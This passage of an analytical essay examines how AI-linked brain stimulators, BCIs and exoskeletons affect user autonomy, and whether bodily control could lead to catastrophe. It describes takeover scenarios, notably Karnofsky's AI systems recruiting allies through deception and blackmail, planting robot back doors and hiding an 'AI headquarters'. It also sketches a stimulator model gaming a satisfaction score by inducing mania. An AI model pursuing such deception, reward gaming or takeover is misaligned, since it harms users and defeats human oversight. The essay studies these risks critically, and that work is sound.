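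Periodic trials without stimulation are the most direct test. Meier and D'Sa suggest asking the patient for her decision and reasons with the device on, then again with it off, and recording the reasons word for word. Most effects of the current fade within a few hours, but years of stimulation may leave changes that last longer. The patient also remembers her first answer, so her second isn't independent of it.

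A trial like this can be cruel. A patient who cannot move may agree to anything that would let her get out of bed, and someone who receives DBS for a psychiatric disorder could become a danger to herself. Meier and D'Sa also insist that a competent patient may refuse to have her settings changed. That is right as medical ethics, but a user whose wishes had shifted in favour of the device could then refuse the test that would reveal the shift.

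Professional guidance leaves much of this open. Meier and D'Sa argue that the UK General Medical Council's rules on consent could require doctors to warn patients, before the implant and before any later treatment, that DBS may influence later decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a recommendation on neurotechnology that mentions autonomy several times, but Richter finds its treatment abstract and general. Neither the rules nor the recommendation settles which of the woman's two wishes a doctor should follow.

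In *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a gap in the law then in force in England and Wales would, in some circumstances, have let doctors use DBS for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent. They wanted specific safeguards. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders*, are less worried, because they hold that psychiatric DBS raises the same ethical issues as drugs or psychotherapy.

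An antidepressant, like deep brain stimulation (DBS), can change what a patient wants, including whether she wants to continue the treatment. The influence of DBS is easier to test because doctors can switch the device off and see the effect within hours, whereas some drugs take weeks to leave the body and the effects of psychotherapy can't be switched off.

### When taking the device away is the loss

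Many users depend on a device because it gives them control. Richter lists examples from earlier work: a person with Parkinson's disease who can move fluently again, someone with a spinal cord injury who operates a robotic arm, and someone with motor neurone disease who can talk to her family through a computer. These people lost control through illness or injury, and would lose it again if the device were removed.

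HealthDay (2025) reports figures that suggest how much a DBS patient could lose. Among the 137 people in a study who completed five years of follow-up, the average score for movement problems without medication, where lower is better, fell from 42.8 before treatment to 21.1 after one year. By five years it had risen to 27.6, still about a third below the starting point. Another 54 people did not complete the five years, and they may have done worse.

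Chin and colleagues' definition of control supports the users' case, because a working implant lets a person reliably achieve more of her goals. Depending on it is no more a loss of control than depending on a wheelchair. A safety rule that treated dependence as a warning sign and encouraged doctors to withdraw devices from people who had come to need them would harm the people it was meant to protect.

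Dependence becomes a control problem when someone else decides whether the device keeps working. A patient who needs her stimulator to move has little bargaining power if its maker changes the terms, and she might accept an update she dislikes rather than lose the ability to move. The company could take advantage of this without changing what she wants.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

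The policy essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* gives the example of Second Sight Medical Products, which made retinal implants for blind people. The company collapsed financially in 2020 and left hundreds of patients with its Argus II implant. The hardware still worked, but patients could not get repairs when parts broke or updates when the software failed.

The users lost control because a company had run out of money. They had not changed their minds, and the implants had not overridden anyone. An ordinary commercial failure can therefore take an ability away from hundreds of people at once, even if no AI system behaves badly.

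The essay proposes that makers of essential neural devices deposit their source code, model weights and software keys with a public trust, which would publish them if the maker went bankrupt or ended support. Basic functions such as walking, grasping and speaking would also have to run on the device itself, so that losing the internet connection could not disable them. The Chicago suit would not meet this second requirement because it depends on a language model on a company's servers.

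Publishing the code would have only partly helped Second Sight's patients. Volunteers can maintain medical software. The essay cites an open-source insulin delivery system that patients developed, which a randomised trial in 2022 found safe and effective. But volunteers can't easily manufacture a spare part for an implant or operate on someone's eye. Patients would also need a fund for repairs and, if a device couldn't be repaired, for its safe removal.

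### Devices that finish the user's sentence

Users also depend on a device in another way when it completes what they are trying to say. A BCI for someone who cannot speak has to turn noisy brain signals into words, and a language model can help by favouring words that make sense together. The policy essay describes a model that does the same for movement, predicting what the user intends and filling in what the signal leaves out.

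The prediction makes communication faster, but it can outweigh the person's own signal. Suppose a nurse asks such a user whether she wants to keep her stimulator on, and the user tries to say "no". In this made-up example, her brain signals favour "no" by three to one, but the language model gives odds of nine to one for "yes", based on the conversation so far. Combining the two gives odds of three to one for "yes", so the computer would say "yes" aloud.

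The user would hear the mistake but would have to correct it through the same system. She may have no other voice, whereas the student who repeated a chatbot's words in the echoborg experiment could stop talking whenever she liked. To consent or say "stop", the user needs either a channel without prediction, such as a switch she can work with an eyelid, or a system that asks her to confirm the word before it speaks.

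A speech BCI that only reads brain signals can influence the user's message without acting on her body, so this problem is not specific to body-coupled systems. A phone that suggests the next word can influence a message in a similar way. But a phone user can ignore the suggestion and type the word herself. Over the years, a person who can't do that may find it hard to say which of her familiar phrases she came up with herself.

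### Changed wishes and dependence in people who use chatbots

Chatbots can also change what people want, but they do it through words. In the persuasion experiments, people could consider an argument and reject it, and most of the effect on their opinions had faded after ten months. Unlike a chatbot, a stimulator can change someone's mood without giving her an argument she could reject, though drugs can do this too.

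A chatbot's influence is harder to test. A user who stops consulting it for a week keeps whatever beliefs it has given her, so a doctor cannot compare her opinions with the chatbot "on" and "off" in an afternoon. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company. A user who asked that adviser whether to keep using it would have much the same problem as a patient who evaluates her stimulator while it is on.

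People can also depend on software-only systems. Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers, like many participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments, can regain the habit fairly quickly. A blind person who relies on a phone app to describe a street has more to lose, but she can install another app if the company closes. An implant patient cannot change supplier without another operation. Dependence on a body-coupled system therefore tends to be deeper and harder to escape, but it is the same kind of dependence.

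Either half of the premise becomes a problem specific to AI only if the system's own behaviour causes the change. Suppose a developer replaced the fixed rule in a stimulator with a model trained to maximise the satisfaction score that the patient enters each evening. Elation raises the score whether or not the tremor improves, so training could favour settings that make her slightly manic, without anyone intending it. She would see no reason to turn the stimulation down. Today's adaptive stimulators can't learn to do this, because they follow fixed rules. A clinician's upper limit on the current would stop the trained model from causing elation only if elation began above that limit, and the Dutch patient became manic at the same current that let him move.

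## Whether control of bodies could lead to catastrophe

The fifth premise is that body-coupled systems can affect enough people to matter to society. A stimulator that makes its wearer slightly manic is serious for her and her family, but not for a whole country. A system could affect a society by acting on a very large number of bodies, or on a few bodies whose movements have consequences for everyone else.

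There are four plausible pathways from control of bodies to harm on that scale:

- one fault or hostile update reaches many devices at once;
- an attacker or AI system controls a few people in decisive posts;
- a state uses the devices to coerce its citizens;
- an AI system that has no robots uses human bodies to do its physical work.

### How many people have such devices

People with DBS are the largest group that anyone has counted. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, from a September 2025 meeting of researchers, doctors and companies, estimates that surgeons have placed at least 300,000 DBS devices. *Deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Gunduz and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. But the previous year's report, *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, gives 300,000 as the number of leads, the wires that carry the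 electrodes. Many patients have one lead on each side of the brain, so the number of people could be much lower. Medtronic's product page *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS and BrainSense™ Electrode Identifier* claims 185,000 patients over more than 30 years, some of whom have presumably died.

Far fewer people have a BCI for movement or communication. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (March 2026), an unsigned tally, puts the number with long-term implants in or on the brain's outer layer at about 100, of which Neuralink accounted for 21. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the company had worked with more than 30 people and had US approval for a larger trial. Neuralink's implant records brain activity so that people with paralysis can operate computers. It does not move their bodies, so it is not a body-coupled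 system in the sense used here.

Powered exoskeletons are harder to count, partly because several patients or workers can share one.

| Group | Approximate number | Compared with OpenAI's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026 | 1.2 billion | – |
| DBS devices ever placed | 300,000 | 1 for every 4,000 |
| People treated with Medtronic's DBS | 185,000 | 1 for every 6,500 |
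| People with long-term cortical BCIs | 100 | 1 for every 12 million |
| Powered exoskeletons | No reliable total | Even a million would be 1 for every 1,200 |

A chatbot that harmed one weekly user in 1,000 would affect 1.2 million people, four times the number of DBS devices ever implanted. Software-only systems now reach far more people than devices that control the body. Devices that need no surgery could spread quickly, since a student team built one in two days. But a catastrophe involving millions of bodies would require a market that does not yet exist.

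### One update that reaches many bodies

Suppose a company sells 40,000 muscle stimulators, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault each day. If the faults are independent, about four people a day have an accident, and the company soon has evidence that something is wrong. Now suppose all the stimulators take their commands from one server, which has the same daily chance of failing. The server runs for 27 years on average before it fails, and then all 40,000 devices fail together. The average is still four faults a day, but the company gets no early warning.

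For this to become a catastrophe, many devices would have to depend on the same model or update, a bad command would have to get past the company's checks, and the devices would have to carry it out before anyone intervened. The movement would also have to injure a large share of the wearers, which is the least likely of these conditions to be met. A sudden squeeze of the hand is dangerous to someone who is driving or holding garden shears, but most people are not doing anything that risky at any given moment. If one wearer in 20 were, the failure would injure 2,000 people.

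At $10,000 per injury, this would cost $20 million, far below the $1.4 billion at which Apollo Research's "bounded" loss of control begins. But if each death counted as a loss of $10 million, 140 deaths would reach the threshold. A large failure could therefore be severe enough to qualify, but it would probably be too easy to contain, because the company could withdraw the update and the wearers could take off the electrodes. An update that permanently disabled implants would do more lasting harm, since each patient might need another operation.

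A company can reduce the danger by sending an update to a few hundred devices first. That works well against faults, but an attacker could write an update that behaves normally until a chosen date, so the devices would still need a hardware limit on current.

### A few people in decisive posts

Controlling one person, rather than millions, could be enough for a catastrophe if that person's decision could cause one. This would work only if she wore a suitable device, the system gained control of it, a movement or a change in her mental state was enough to produce the decision, and her colleagues let the decision stand.

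Few important posts let someone cause a catastrophe with a single movement. A stimulator might make a minister's hand sign an order, but it could not make her answer her officials' questions about it, and she would disown the signature as soon as the current stopped. Armed forces also require two people to act together to launch a nuclear weapon. A pilot or train driver can seriously harm hundreds of people with one movement, but not a whole society.

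A device that acts on the brain might have more influence. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes systems that detect a state such as anxiety or overload and stimulate the brain to correct it. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet that monitors helicopter pilots' mental state. These devices only read signals, but Kamienski expects the next stage to add stimulation. He worries that such a system could narrow the options a soldier considers while she still feels in control, though he doubts it could implant motives or goals.

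A commander whose device kept her calm might overlook a warning that would otherwise have alarmed her. If every officer at headquarters wore the same device, her colleagues might overlook it too, and a rule that two people must agree would offer less protection than it seems to. This is the most credible version of the pathway, although it is a conjecture about equipment armies do not yet use.

Decision-makers are also vulnerable without any device. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies into cooperating. The victim of a threat can still explain her decision convincingly. A government could also bar people in decisive posts from using body-coupled devices, much as it bars phones from secure rooms.

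### A state that controls its citizens' brains

Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs raise the risk of a permanent worldwide dictatorship. He counts this as an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In his terms BCIs are a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

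1. Citizens have devices that can both read and stimulate their brains.
2. The state reads their thoughts and finds dissent that cameras and informers would miss.
3. It punishes dissent with pain, or stimulates loyalty and suppresses anger.
4. Revolts and coups become impossible, while nuclear weapons deter invasion.
5. Democracies still collapse into dictatorships occasionally, but dictatorships no longer end.
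6. Eventually every country is a dictatorship.

A simple model, which is not Rafferty's, shows how much depends on the fifth step. Let a be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given decade, and b the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run the share of free countries is

b / (a + b).

If a free country has a 10 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each decade, and a dictatorship has the same chance of becoming free, half of all countries are free in the long run. If dictatorships never end and every country starts out free, 35 percent remain free after a century and about half a percent after five centuries. But if dictatorships have just a 1 percent chance of ending each decade, the long-run share of free countries is 9 percent. Rafferty's conclusion that every free country eventually falls for good therefore requires dictatorships that practically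 never end, not just ones that last longer. The model also assumes that free countries learn nothing from watching others fall.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that stimulation could make people loyal. Rafferty cites experiments from the 1960s onwards in which stimulation evoked or suppressed emotions, and more recent work on linking emotions to particular concepts. He infers that a state could attach affection to a leader or make anger at the government impossible. Stimulation can certainly alter emotions, and some patients have become manic after DBS, but mania doesn't make people obedient. Kamienski also doubts that motives can be implanted. Causing pain is much easier, but a state could use it to punish thoughts only if it could read them.

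Supplying everyone with a device would also be difficult. Medtronic's figures imply about 6,000 patients a year. At that rate, a country of ten million would need about 1,600 years. A determined government could train more surgeons, but those surgeons could refuse, and the public would have years to resist. Devices that need no surgery could spread faster, but people can take them off. Rafferty cites a forecast that the BCI market would grow from $1.36 billion in 2019 to $3.85 billion in 2027. He calls this growth of 283 percent, but it is 183 percent. Sales of devices for healthcare and games are also weak evidence about whether anyone can control political loyalty.

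One defence he considers is international agreements to discourage non-medical BCIs, as treaties have done for landmines and chemical weapons, but a BCI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that inspectors could track. Another is an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack, which might free people by disabling their implants but could also disable the stimulators that patients need in order to move.

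Rafferty describes mainly a human threat. A dictator who tortures people through implants is in control of the system, so the case does not meet definitions of loss of control that require an AI system to be outside anyone's control. It would come much closer if the officials who ran the system had implants themselves. Rafferty imagines software that scans brain data and automatically punishes disloyal thoughts. If that software went wrong in a state where every official had an implant, there might be nobody left who was able to want it switched off.

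### Human bodies as an AI system's hands

An AI system with a harmful aim might need to build, carry or repair things but have no robots to do the work. It could then try to take control of people who wear exoskeletons or muscle stimulators, make them do the work, and use the results to become independent of people.

In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky explains how such a system might gain physical power without touching anyone. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperate to overthrow humanity. He estimates that if the first such system arrived around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or promises. These allies could rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities would struggle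 to detect because people would officially own it. Other people could manufacture robots without knowing that they contained hidden back doors.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* also describes a powerful AI that has no body but can give people instructions and control existing robots and laboratory equipment. None of this requires a device that moves someone's limbs.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, study how AI could speed up physical production, whether or not its aims are harmful. They expect a stage of "AI-directed human labour" before robots can do most of the work. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate whole projects. They estimate the gain in output from three factors:

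- about 2 times from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best;
- about 3 times from running organisations better;
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs.

They multiply these factors to get 12, which they round to about 10. They call their work a rough research note. The best firms are probably more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two factors could count some of the gain twice. Without the first factor, the result would be 6.

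All of these gains come from advice, planning and extra workers, and workers control their own muscles when they follow the advice. Davidson and Hadshar come closest to discussing bodily control in a footnote, where they say wages might become more equal if AI directed people's motions and made workers easier to substitute for one another. A muscle stimulator might shorten training for an unfamiliar movement, but stimulated muscles tire within minutes, so a worker using one would be a poor substitute for a worker following instructions through an earpiece.

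| Workers | Why they act | Advantage for the AI system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired people | Pay | They bring their own skills and solve small problems unprompted | They can quit or report what they have seen |
| Persuaded people | Belief or loyalty | They may work unpaid and keep secrets | They can change their minds |
| Instructed people | Habit or pay | They can do unfamiliar tasks straight away | They may stop when an instruction seems wrong |
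| People in coupled devices | Current or mechanical force | They cannot always refuse a movement | They tire, need fitted devices and are few in number |
| Robots | Commands | They need neither pay nor consent | Large numbers take years to build |

Hiring people is also cheap. At the $13 to $26 an hour that Davidson and Hadshar give for US labourers, hiring 1,000 people for a 40-hour week would cost $520,000 to $1.04 million. An AI system that could earn money on the scale Karnofsky imagines could easily pay that.

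Bodily control would be most useful to an AI system if people understood what it was doing and refused to help, even for money. But someone would have to force the devices onto them, so the system would already need obedient guards or robots, unless it took over devices that people were already wearing. It might move warehouse workers' exoskeletons against the workers' will, for example, but they could do little useful work for it before someone cut the power. Once robots are capable and numerous enough, the system would not need human bodies.

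### Giving up control a little at a time

People might also hand over control of their bodies without anyone forcing a device on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence through small steps, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system plotting to seize power. They say that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because both depend on human work. Firms need employees, who spend their wages on what they want, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Anyone who resists the change loses ground to competitors who accept it.

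The same pressure could spread body-coupled devices. A warehouse might first offer exoskeletons to workers who want to protect their backs, then let AI software set the pace of work. Workers who declined would move fewer boxes and might lose their jobs. Rival warehouses would have to do the same. Each worker would have consented, but refusing would become harder and harder.

Armies are a more worrying case. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. They fear that autonomous weapons will remove this restraint. An exoskeleton that could aim and hold a soldier's arm might weaken it too, even though the state still employed the soldier. Bodily control could therefore extend their argument, because a state might need a soldier's body without needing her cooperation.

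This added risk is probably temporary. A state that could build autonomous weapons would have little reason to put reluctant soldiers inside them. And as long as employers and armies still need human bodies, people can refuse to put on the suit, which gives them some bargaining power that workers replaced by robots don't have.

Gradual losses also call for different remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes them as the result of many systems and small disruptions, which weaken society until one event triggers a catastrophe. In the scenario it models, AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection must come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs. A kill switch on each exoskeleton, for example, would not help a worker who would lose her job for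 using the switch.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such scenarios underestimate resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the trend but not feedback that slows or reverses it, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. He uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

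Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. This suggests that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. The objection seems especially strong for body-coupled devices. A worker may hardly notice when software takes over decisions at head office, but she will notice a machine pulling her arm, and a trade union could easily explain the grievance to the public.

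### Whether joining people to AI would keep them in control

Musk has long argued the opposite, that a fast connection between brains and computers would let people keep up with AI. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. On this view, the danger comes from AI that develops separately from people, and a BCI is part of the remedy.

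This is partly true for individuals, since an implant can restore some of the control that a paralysed person has lost. But the implant gives her no control over AI systems elsewhere, and Musk's argument depends on BCIs giving humanity as a whole that control.

A faster connection also speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 seconds to judge an AI system's proposal and five seconds to type her answer. A perfect BCI could save her the five seconds of typing, but if the system made a proposal every second, she could still judge only one in 20. To keep up, she would need help with the judging, and if AI supplied that help, it would be partly supervising itself.

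Kamienski gives a reason to think that a closer connection could reduce control, though he does not discuss Musk's argument. He compares a BCI that adjusts its user's mental state to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. People already accept wrong answers from chatbots, and he worries that advice delivered inside the brain would feel like the person's own judgement. Rafferty's argument supports the same conclusion, because a BCI that lets a person send commands to a machine could also let a government send commands to that person.

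Competition is also a problem for Musk's remedy. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that hand decisions to AI. If a person with a brain-computer interface was still slower than AI working alone, her employer would still have a competitive reason to hand her decisions to AI. The remedy would work only if she contributed something that the AI could not do as well without her.

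### Assumptions behind the arguments

Critics of existential-risk research argue that its scenarios seem plausible partly because important assumptions go unstated. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, models based on an assumption of accelerating growth, and descriptions of AI as if it were a person. Few of the papers discussed infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or people's ability to respond.

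Their search ended in September 2024 and excluded blogs and research notes, so it could not cover the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues, Karnofsky, or Davidson and Hadshar. Some of these writers state their assumptions. Karnofsky, for instance, asks readers to suppose that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and postpones the question of why they would. An unstated assumption can also be true. But when a scenario needs several things to happen, each one lowers its probability. If an AI system's use of human bodies to act physically depended on four conditions, and each had a 30 percent chance once the previous ones were met, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The 30 percent is invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures.

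Bareis and colleagues recommend focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require. For body-coupled systems, people can already investigate many of these conditions, such as how many devices take updates from one server, whether workers can refuse to wear an exoskeleton without losing their jobs, and whether an army lets software hold a soldier's arm.
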